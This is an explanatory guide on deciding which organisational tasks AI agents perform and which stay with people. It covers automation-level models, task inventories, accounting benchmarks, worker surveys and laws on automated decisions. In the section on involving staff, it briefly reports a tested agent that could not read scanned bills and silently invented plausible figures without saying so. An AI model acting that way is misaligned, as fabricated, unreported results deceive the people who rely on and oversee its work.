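# Deciding which tasks an AI agent should perform and which should stay with people in an organisation

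## What is being decided, and where the question comes from

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since 1951, initially for air traffic control. AI agents now raise the same question in ordinary office work. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, changing records, sending messages or spending money, whereas a chatbot only answers. An organisation that deploys an agent has to decide what it may do alone, what it may do under supervision, and what a person must do.

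An organisation cannot choose between an AI agent and a person for a whole job at once, because even a single duty can involve several different tasks. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her coat arrived with a torn lining and asks for her £80 back. The shop may list this duty as "handle refunds", but someone or something has to read the message, find the order, judge whether the claim is true and whether the shop's policy covers it, send the money, and reply to the customer. Somebody also has to answer for the decision if it turns out to be wrong.

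These tasks differ in how hard they are and how they can cause harm. Paying is trivial for software, which only has to send one instruction to the payment system, but it is also the point at which a mistake costs money. Judging the claim is harder, but a wrong judgement does no harm until someone acts on it. A careless reply can promise money that the shop never meant to pay, even though writing it looks like the safest part. A manager who asks whether an agent can "do refunds" is asking about all of these tasks at once and will get a muddled answer.

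### The terms

A step is the smallest piece of work that an organisation can assign separately to an agent or a person. Reading a claim is one step and paying it is another. Allocation is deciding who performs each step and under what supervision. Authority is what the organisation permits an agent to do. It has to be enforced in the software as well as written down, because a rule against refunds above £100 is weak if the payment tool accepts any amount. The accountable owner is the named person who answers for the result of a delegated step. Oversight, as defined in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), means the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override the behaviour of an automated system.

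Performing a step and having authority over it are different things. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) considers research teams that include AI systems, and separates the activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority to turn a result into a consequential decision. It attaches authority to particular actions, so an actor may have permission to propose but not to execute, or may spot a problem but have no power to stop the work. The distinction applies fairly easily to the shop, where the agent could recommend the refund, a member of staff could approve it, and the agent could then make the payment.

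Zheng and colleagues warn that in arrangements like this, whoever selects the evidence can steer a decision without having the final say. If the agent writes the summary of the torn-lining claim and the approver reads nothing else, the agent has more influence than its formal authority suggests. They argue that a person's approval is substantive only if that person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and, in practice, overrule the recommendation.

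### Can the agent do it, may it, and is it better that it does?

People discussing delegation often confuse these questions. Testing an agent on suitable cases can show whether it can do a step. Whether it is allowed to do the step depends on the law, contracts and the organisation's own rules. A manager may change a rule because of a good test result, but the result does not itself grant permission. Whether it is better for the agent to do the step depends on what a person would cost, how often each would make mistakes, how fast the customer needs an answer, and what happens to the work that people keep.

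The answers can easily differ. Suppose the shop's agent judges damage claims as accurately as the staff do. The shop may still have a person decide claims above £500, because it wants someone to be accountable for large sums. Below that limit, it may let the agent decide but gain nothing if a member of staff checks every decision and the checking takes as long as judging the claims used to.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) centres on the difference between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and treats this as a design choice separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow, simple task.

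They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which an agent's tools limit. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. The shop can therefore control the two separately, limiting agency by taking the payment tool away from the agent, or limiting autonomy by leaving the tool in place and requiring a person's consent each time the agent uses it.

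### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The best-known early answer to the allocation question is a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, published in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. On this list, people are better at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at five: responding fast and applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

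On a literal reading, the designer gives each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. This produces a decent first sketch for the refund, in which the machine looks up the order and makes the payment, and a person judges the claim.

The list becomes outdated as machines gain abilities it assigned to people. De Winter and Dodou noted in 2011 that machine learning had already brought inductive reasoning to computers, and an agent that can read a rambling complaint and draft a suitable answer has still more of those abilities. Fitts and his co-authors had acknowledged this possibility, writing that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. The list also leaves out cost, safety and job satisfaction, and it doesn't help with steps that people and machines both do well or both do badly. In 1962, Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

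De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. They defend the list as a theory that explains which functions people have automated, and say that its aim, seen this way, is not to guide engineering decisions. That may well be right, but a shop deciding who should handle its refund requests still needs guidance.

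Another weakness of a list of this kind is that it assigns each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on the remote control of undersea vehicles, described a scale with ten levels. At the lowest, the computer gives the person no help. Around the middle, it suggests an action and carries it out if the person agrees. One level higher, it acts unless the person objects in time. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, traces the long history of such scales back to this one.

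Ten levels are still awkward if the whole job has to sit at one of them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions and let the designer choose a level for each: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Applied to the torn coat, with settings that a shop might plausibly choose, the model looks like this:

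| Function | What it involves in the refund | A possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finding the order, the delivery record and the customer's photographs | The agent works alone |
| Analysing it | Comparing the claim with the refund policy and the photographs | The agent works alone and shows its sources |
| Deciding | Accepting the claim, refusing it or asking for more evidence | The agent recommends; a person decides on refusals and on sums above £100 |
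| Acting | Paying the customer and writing to her | The agent acts after the decision; the payment tool enforces the agreed sum |

If the shop used one level for everything, a level strict enough for the payment would require staff to approve every order lookup, while one loose enough for the lookup would let the agent pay out money without anybody's consent. Separate levels also make later corrections easier. When too many false claims get through, the manager can set a stricter level for the decision without changing the others.

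The four functions still depend on one another. If the agent retrieves the wrong order, the person will make a decision about the wrong coat. None of the four includes being accountable for the result, so the accountable owner needs a separate entry.

Such models may not reliably predict what happens in a working system. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to their fellow researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is therefore safer to use the levels as a vocabulary for setting permissions than to predict how well a person and an agent will perform together.

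### Levels defined by what the user does

Scales made for AI agents differ in what they measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, groups them by whether they are based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. The five-level scale by Feng and colleagues is based on the user's role.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on demand. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads, asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge, and may not let the user take control directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential action.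 At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

This is probably the most practical of the three approaches for an organisation, because it describes what a member of staff will have to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts it for organisations. However, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In the refund case that is the customer, while the person who approves the payment works for the shop. A company that uses the scale should therefore read "user" as the member of staff who supervises the agent, and should decide separately what the customer may ask for.

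A higher level does not always mean more danger. Feng and colleagues point out that agents at levels 4 and 5 carry similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to reach the same outcome. A member of staff who clicks "approve" on every refund is effectively an observer rather than an approver.

The level can also vary within one agent's work. In *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), an actor's level depends on the authority that the task requires, the context and the rules of the collaboration. The levels are based on four kinds of authority: to perform a defined task, to break it into parts, to start it, and to modify the collaboration itself. The authority to start work is easy to overlook. An agent that searches delivery records for damaged parcels and begins refunds unprompted has a good deal more authority than one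 that pays a refund when a customer asks, even though both use the same payment tool.

### The objection that automation changes the work left to people

All these methods divide up existing work. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that this is the wrong way to begin. (MABA-MABA, "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for Fitts's list.) Dividing work by comparative strengths assumes a machine can take over a function without changing anything around it. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative: it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to stop asking who does what and ask how people and automation can get along.

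Suppose the agent at the refund desk takes all the easy claims. Staff who used to see dozens of plain cases for each doubtful one now see only the doubtful ones. Their work gets harder, and they stop seeing the ordinary claims that helped them spot an odd one. The manager's staffing plan no longer fits either, because it is based on the old average time per claim. A comparison of how well the agent and the staff handle a typical refund would not show these effects.

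De Winter and Dodou collect replies from several researchers. Gavan Lintern thought that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation. Sheridan observed that human–machine cooperation still had to be defined in useful terms. De Winter and Dodou say that theories of cooperation are hard to test, and that they give designers a broad view of what to consider but no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function.

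The worry about how automation changes people's work was older than the critics allowed. The 1951 report urged great caution about assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it fails, and mentioned that skills are lost through disuse. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Two years before Dekker and Woods raised their objection, Parasuraman and colleagues cited the way automation changes human activity as a reason to choose its type and level carefully.

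Designers continued to ask how to divide work between people and machines, but they broadened the question. Some worked on dynamic allocation, in which a function can pass between person and machine as circumstances change, for instance when the person's workload rises. The 2013 article *Function allocation in complex systems* shifted the emphasis from single tasks to the whole work system, and called for the people who commission, sponsor and use a system to join its designers in the discussion. Mitchell and colleagues have since applied an older worry to AI agents, arguing that extended use erodes the abilities people need to supervise them.

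The objection seems right about the effects of automation, but the organisation still has to make the decision. Somebody has to configure whether the shop's payment system accepts an instruction from the agent without a person's consent. Dekker and Woods do undermine the habit of comparing the agent with a person doing today's job, since that job will change as soon as the agent starts. The comparison has to cover the work that remains, and the organisation has to revisit it once people have adapted.

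## Breaking a job into steps that can be assigned

A manager who wants to compare an agent with a person first needs a list of what the job contains, including the work that will stay with people. Job descriptions are a poor source because they name duties such as "closes the monthly accounts" but leave out most of the steps involved. It works better to trace recent cases, following each from its arrival until it needed no more attention, and to ask the people involved what they looked at, what they did and whose consent they needed. Twenty or thirty cases will probably be enough, provided they include some that went wrong.

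### Where one step ends and the next begins

A new step starts wherever the work needs different information, a different permission or a different person to be responsible for the result. In the torn-coat refund, judging the claim and paying it are separate steps because paying requires permission to move money. Typing the amount and clicking "send" are one step because both actions need the same information and permission, and the same person is responsible for the result.

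Dividing a job into much smaller steps is possible but not useful. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 people doing realistic office tasks on their computers. The average recording contained about 5,800 mouse and keyboard actions, or 981 after the researchers merged repeated keystrokes and scrolling. They then grouped the actions by purpose, so that adjusting column widths, making a header bold and adding borders became one step, formatting the sheet. They argue that people and agents should divide work by these steps rather than by single actions.

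For each step, the inventory records the inputs, the output, how often the step occurs, how long it takes, the known exceptions and the test of a correct result. For judging a refund claim, the inputs are the customer's message and photographs, the order and the refund policy. The output is a decision to accept, refuse or ask for more evidence. The shop might have 40 such claims a week at six minutes each, with gifts and very old orders as exceptions. The test could be that a second member of staff, given the same evidence, reaches the same decision. The test is usually the hardest entry to write, but without it the organisation has no way to check an agent's work later.

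### Closing the monthly accounts

At the end of each month, a company's finance staff compare its records with those of its bank, card processor and suppliers, correct the mistakes and finalise the month's totals. In accounting, reconciliation means comparing two records of the same money and explaining every difference.

Suppose the shop's ledger, its own record of transactions, shows £48,000 in the bank, which is £250 more than the bank statement shows. The bank has taken a £170 fee that nobody entered in the ledger, and the £80 refund for the torn coat has gone out twice. The fee needs a routine entry. The second refund needs somebody to find out what happened and decide whether to ask the customer for the money back. A plan to "automate reconciliation" covers both, and a good deal else:

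| Step | Test of a correct result | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the statement, card report and ledger | Every account is there, and opening balances equal last month's closing balances | The agent works alone and can read but not change the records |
| Match payments to ledger entries | Amounts and references agree, and no entry has two matches | The agent or ordinary matching software works alone |
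| Explain what remains unmatched | Each explanation cites a document that supports it | The agent proposes; a bookkeeper checks |
| Draft correcting entries | The account, amount and document are right | The agent drafts; the ledger software calculates the totals |
| Approve and post the corrections | The approver has seen the documents and did not draft the entry | A person decides |
| Sign off the account | No difference remains without an explanation | A named accountant signs |

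Some business software already splits the work in a similar way. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for estimating the month's costs, posting assets, resolving posting errors, reviewing balances and matching invoices between companies in the same group.

An agent can be good at one step of a job and bad at the next. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on bundles of synthetic invoices, bank statements and contracts. The models had to write the ledger entries, produce a balance sheet and flag any contradictions between the documents. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of cases. DeepSeek Chat did so in under 7%, but when the researchers ran its entries through ordinary ledger software, 47% of the balance sheets were right. An organisation should therefore have ledger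 software calculate the totals. In one set of tests, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents, which is a good reason for a bookkeeper to check the cited documents even when the sums look right.

Improving one step can also damage another. When Tumpati and colleagues showed models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries, the balance sheets improved by 30 to 33 percentage points, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictions between documents. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the newest, so these rates are out of date. But the uneven performance across steps still matters for the inventory. ERP News reports a similar pattern in a benchmark where models classified transactions and wrote journal entries with over 90% accuracy but did much worse on the month-end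 close.

A small overall error isn't very reassuring either. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models in an experiment by the research team Penrose Labs finished a real company's first month with balances typically within 1% of a human accountant's. One per cent of the shop's £48,000 is £480, which is more than enough to hide both the fee and the second refund.

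The step of explaining differences should also allow the answer "not yet known", because an agent that must always give an explanation may well give a false one. In a test case from *OfficeTown* (2026), an agent has to reconcile customer deposits, card payments and supplier credits, and identify what further evidence is needed to justify an adjustment.

### Why a step's neighbours matter

Choosing the best performer for each step separately can give a bad result for the whole process, because every hand-over between an agent and a person takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a process as a sequence of steps in which an agent may perform several neighbouring steps while a person checks only the last result. If handling and checking that result takes *t* minutes, and the agent gets the steps right with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on,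 the expected time for the chain is *t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …).

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and the agent gets each of three steps right nine times in ten. If the agent does all three steps, with one check at the end, the job takes about 14 minutes. A bookkeeper could do the middle step by hand in five minutes, less than the 11 minutes the agent and its checker would need for that step alone. But if the manager assigns her that step, the total rises to about 27 minutes, because the agent's first result now needs its own check before she can use it.

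Dividing by the chance of success assumes that the checker notices every failure and repeats the chain until it succeeds. The formula also counts only time, so it leaves out the harm from a wrong payment made halfway through. The inventory should therefore list the steps separately and in their true order, even if one agent will do several in a row, so that the organisation can still require a person's approval before the payment.

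Demirer and colleagues tested the idea partly on the Process Classification Framework, a catalogue in which practitioners have listed the steps of common business processes in order. Among its 13,482 steps, those that people do with AI appeared next to one another far more often than they would by chance. An organisation can also use such a catalogue as a first draft of its inventory, but somebody has to correct it against real cases because it describes companies in general.

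### A rating of 18,796 tasks

The Agent Delegability Index in *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) gives a broad estimate of how much ordinary work agents could take over. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated every task statement in the US government's database of occupations. They rated what publicly available agents could technically do in October 2026, regardless of what employers choose or the law allows. The two models disagreed on 32.5% of tasks, and the index uses the lower rating for those.

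| Level | What it means | Share of task statements |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful role | The agent cannot do or noticeably speed up any substantial part | 25.9% |
| Assistance | A person does the task, with drafts, searches or suggestions from the AI | 24.1% |
| Partial delegation | The agent completes substantial parts; a person does an essential step or reviews the work | 47.6% |
| Full delegation | The agent completes the task; a person only assigns it and accepts the result | 2.4% |

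Full delegation was most likely for tasks that the models estimated would take a person about 12 minutes. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that longer tasks combine several steps, and that a single step requiring a person limits the whole task to partial delegation. If so, many tasks in that large third group contain steps that an agent could do alone, and an organisation has to split the tasks to identify those steps.

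The models also recorded four barriers to full delegation. A physical barrier means the task needs a body. An accountability barrier means a law, licence or professional liability requires a person to perform the task or sign it. A trust barrier means the task depends on in-person care or persuasion, and an access barrier means it depends on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. A task can have more than one barrier. Access was the most frequent barrier in office work, affecting 64% of professionals' tasks and 74% of managers', after weighting for importance and frequency. Accountability affected 45% of professionals' tasks but only 11% of clerks'.

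For an organisation, the barriers are probably more useful than the scores, because different barriers need different responses. The shop can remove an access barrier by giving the agent a login, if it accepts the risk, but it cannot waive a legal requirement for a person's signature.

The two models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A group of student raters led by one of the authors rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. Their ratings agreed with the models' joint rating at 0.85 and matched it exactly on 71% of tasks. Of the 50 tasks the people put at full delegation, the models had put 42 at partial delegation. They differed mostly over whether somebody still has to check a result the agent can produce from start to finish. The original plan was for three people to rate 1,500 tasks each, but this was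 reduced to save time and money. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so the study cannot show how far people agree with one another.

The index's main limit is that the models and the people both rated written descriptions, without observing an agent or a person doing the work. The ratings also varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.3% of task time was at least partly delegable according to Sonnet's ratings and 51.4% according to Haiku's. When the system prompt described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks it rated as at least partly delegable rose from 37.6% to 56.8%.

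Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give bank statement reconciliation as an example of a task that an agent can complete from start to finish if it has access to both systems. Tumpati and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on what "reconciling" includes, although they tested older models on a harder task. An organisation may be able to fully delegate matching the entries but not explaining the differences.

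### What workers want

People's preferences about delegation are separate from what agents can do. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors shape these preferences: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. They collected about five answers from an online panel for each of 100 tasks, with choices ranging from no AI help to full automation. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any of the tasks. They most often wanted a person to lead with AI assistance. Their preferences correlated most strongly with trust and had no statistically significant correlation with risk or motivation. Respondents disagreed so much about the same task that five answers are weak evidence of what people want for any one task.

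Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks from their own jobs. They also had 52 AI experts rate what agents could do. Workers rated how much they wanted an AI system to do each task completely, on a five-point scale. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, and the most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Enthusiasm was usually moderate, with only about 7% of tasks averaging four or more. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about only 17.1% of tasks.

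The survey also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a task needs a person. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input to do its best. At H3 the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent cannot finish successfully without human input, and at H5 it needs a person's involvement throughout. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level.

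Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for the remaining quarter or so, the experts saw more need for a person than the workers did. Some of this gap may come from the wording of the question. Workers rated how much collaboration a task would *need* to be done effectively, so their answers mix what they want with a technical judgement. The experts based their ratings on agents as of early 2025, so the ratings are now too old to settle what is feasible.

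Workers' desire to hand over a task correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' views of its feasibility, so a manager can't infer one from the other. Staff preferences can show which work people find tedious and where they are likely to resist an agent or quietly work around it. The organisation has to grade separately how often the agent would be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. A bookkeeper may be delighted to lose a step that is dangerous to give away, or may defend a dull one because her job depends on it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that fears about job security or surveillance may have kept some workers from answering honestly. Customers and others who would bear the mistakes had no say in either survey. The inventory should record staff preferences in their own column, apart from any estimate of what the agent can do.

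### Why the people who do the work should help make the list

The stronger reason for involving staff is that they know about steps nobody has written down. Wang and colleagues saw skilled workers open files midway through a task to check them, and reread the instructions during long tasks. Two of the three people who designed a company web page, but none of the agents, made it work on phones and tablets without being asked.

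Missing steps of this kind may matter more as agents improve. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), agents built financial spreadsheets, and reviewers sorted the causes of wrong calculations. Among the stronger agents, 85% of the faulty attempts came from misreading instructions or skipping standard practice that an expert would apply by default, and 13% came from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. An accountant can add the standard practice to the list of steps before the agent starts.

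Writing down the steps can also help the agent itself. One agent that Wang and colleagues tested could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. This is a silent error, a wrong result that looks correct. When the researchers gave the agent the steps a person had followed, which were to open the bills one by one and combine the figures at the end, it did the task correctly.

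Staff are unlikely to describe their work candidly if they think the list of steps will be used to decide who loses a job, so managers should tell them its purpose before they start. Managers should also ask the people who receive the output about the work, since they often know which mistakes get through.

### Whole jobs and leftover exceptions

Giving the agent the whole job avoids this effort but may not save time. In the recordings by Wang and colleagues, people who used AI for a particular step worked 24.3% faster than those without AI, while people who used it for an entire task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair the result. The slowdown is weak evidence because, by the study's own percentages, only about a dozen people used AI at all, about three of them used it for a whole task, and those three tended to know less about the work. In a separate trial,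 an agent got stuck looking for files for a data analysis. Once a person found them, the agent completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than the person working alone.

Even a careful split can leave people with a bad job. If the agent matches all the routine transactions, the bookkeeper is left with only the exceptions, just as the refund staff get only the doubtful claims. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño warn that an index like theirs can reduce a worker to the tasks an agent cannot do.

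The inventory can prevent some of this if it lists what the agent must hand over with each exception. For the second £80 refund, the bookkeeper needs both payment records, the customer's message, the matches the agent tried and the name of whoever authorised each payment. If she receives only a line reading "unmatched item, £80", she has to collect the records, repeat the matching and look for an explanation herself.

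## Steps the law or accountability reserves for a person

Before it tests the agent on any of the listed steps, the organisation should mark those that a person has to perform. Some need a person even if the agent does them better. An agent might judge misconduct more consistently than a company's managers, but from July 2027 a Californian employer that lets it dismiss people on its own will be breaking the law. Testing the agent on that decision first would waste money, and if it scored well, whoever had to refuse to use it would be under pressure.

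If the law or accountability requires a person to make a decision, the agent can only advise, so later tests should measure whether people decide better with its advice than without it.

A step may need a person because a law requires one, because a profession reserves the work for people with a licence, or because the organisation has decided that someone should answer to those affected. The inventory should record which reason applies. An organisation can drop its own rule at any time, so it should also record why it made the rule. Otherwise, a manager who needs to cut costs may treat the rule as an old habit.

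### What the law requires

Some legal rules on automated decisions require a person to make the decision, while others require only that a person checks it, or that the individual affected is notified or can contest it.

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone | A person decides, unless an exception applies; the exceptions carry safeguards, usually including human intervention on request | In force |
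| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same kind of decision | A person decides in most cases that use sensitive data such as health records; in other cases notice, human intervention on request and a way to contest | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI systems, including many used in employment | Competent people oversee the system, and those affected receive notice; a person need not make every decision | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
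| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | A person corroborates any decision that rests mainly on the system; the employee receives notice | From 1 July 2027 |

As written, Article 22 is the strictest of these. The leading judgment on it, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, sets three conditions for it to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Refusing an £80 refund for a torn coat probably doesn't affect a customer that significantly, but cutting off their credit might.

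When Article 22's conditions are met, the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person affected objects. A company can still automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

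The SCHUFA case matters most to organisations that plan to have an agent recommend and a person sign. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is poor. The EU Court of Justice therefore held that producing a score is a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a determining role in the outcome. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape the rules because it had not formally decided anything, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

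So a decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. The judgment dealt with a score that one company passed to another, so we have to infer how it applies to an agent and a manager in the same company. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 cover that situation more directly. They require human involvement to be more than token, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A manager who automatically signs the dismissals an agent recommends would not meet that standard. A high rate of agreement does not prove that she is doing this, since the agent may be right, but the company should be able to show what she looked at and why she agreed.

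The wording of Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in its Digital Omnibus package, but a draft from the Council of the EU appears to have removed that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports, and talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. The existing text applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a new one.

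The UK has relaxed its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* also records. A company may now automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, with some exceptions. The new rules treat a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, so a British company cannot avoid them by having someone approve decisions in name only, just as it could not under the EU rule. A shop that sells in both the UK and the EU needs to apply the EU rule to its EU customers, even if it runs one agent for everyone.

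Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirements, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to decide each case, but for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

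Amendments to the Act have postponed these duties. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the amendments as in force since 27 July 2026. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to many of the same decisions, so the delay does not leave those decisions unregulated.

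California's rule is narrower and more concrete. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An agent that only makes recommendations counts as such a system if its recommendation assists a person's decision and materially affects someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

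National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A person checks the employee's file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the output to discipline her. The check works here because the file contains information missing from the timecards. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, and a reviewer who rereads a faulty timecard will see the same wrong information. An employer that wants the check to catch mistakes should require a second source.

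An employee dismissed in this way must receive a separate written notice. It must name a contact and state that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and that the employer may not retaliate. She can also ask for a description of her own data that the system used, but she has no right under the statute to have anyone reconsider the decision. The penalty is $500 per violation. Once someone proves in a case that the employer used such a system, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. Since the law does not define "primarily", a cautious employer will keep records as though every such decision were covered.

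SB 947 does not apply to hiring. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and would have applied to independent contractors as well as employees.

### Licences and signatures

Professional rules may reserve a step for a person even where no general law on automated decisions applies. A recent California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that another new state law bans lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI.

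Rules of this kind let the organisation split the work. A clinic's agent can collect test results and draft a letter, provided a doctor makes the clinical judgement. In the monthly accounts, the agent can gather the evidence for each balance while the named accountant signs. By signing, she states that she is satisfied, so the organisation has to give her what she needs to reach that judgement. Before it delegates any part of a licensed person's work, the organisation should ask the professional body whether that person must do the work, supervise it or only sign it. It should also ask the person's insurer whether the policy covers work that an agent prepared. The answers often differ between professions and countries.

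### Who answers when the agent is wrong

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, a traveller could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

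Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and held the company responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

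The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than a wrong action. Still, it is hard to see why a company should be liable for a false statement on its website but not for a wrong payment by software it allowed to make payments. The shop should assume it is liable for what its refund agent promises and does.

The software's supplier may also be liable. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court let a rejected job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The court did not decide whether any discrimination had taken place. A company can also try to recover its losses from a supplier if their contract allows it, but a customer it owes money should not have to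 wait while it does so.

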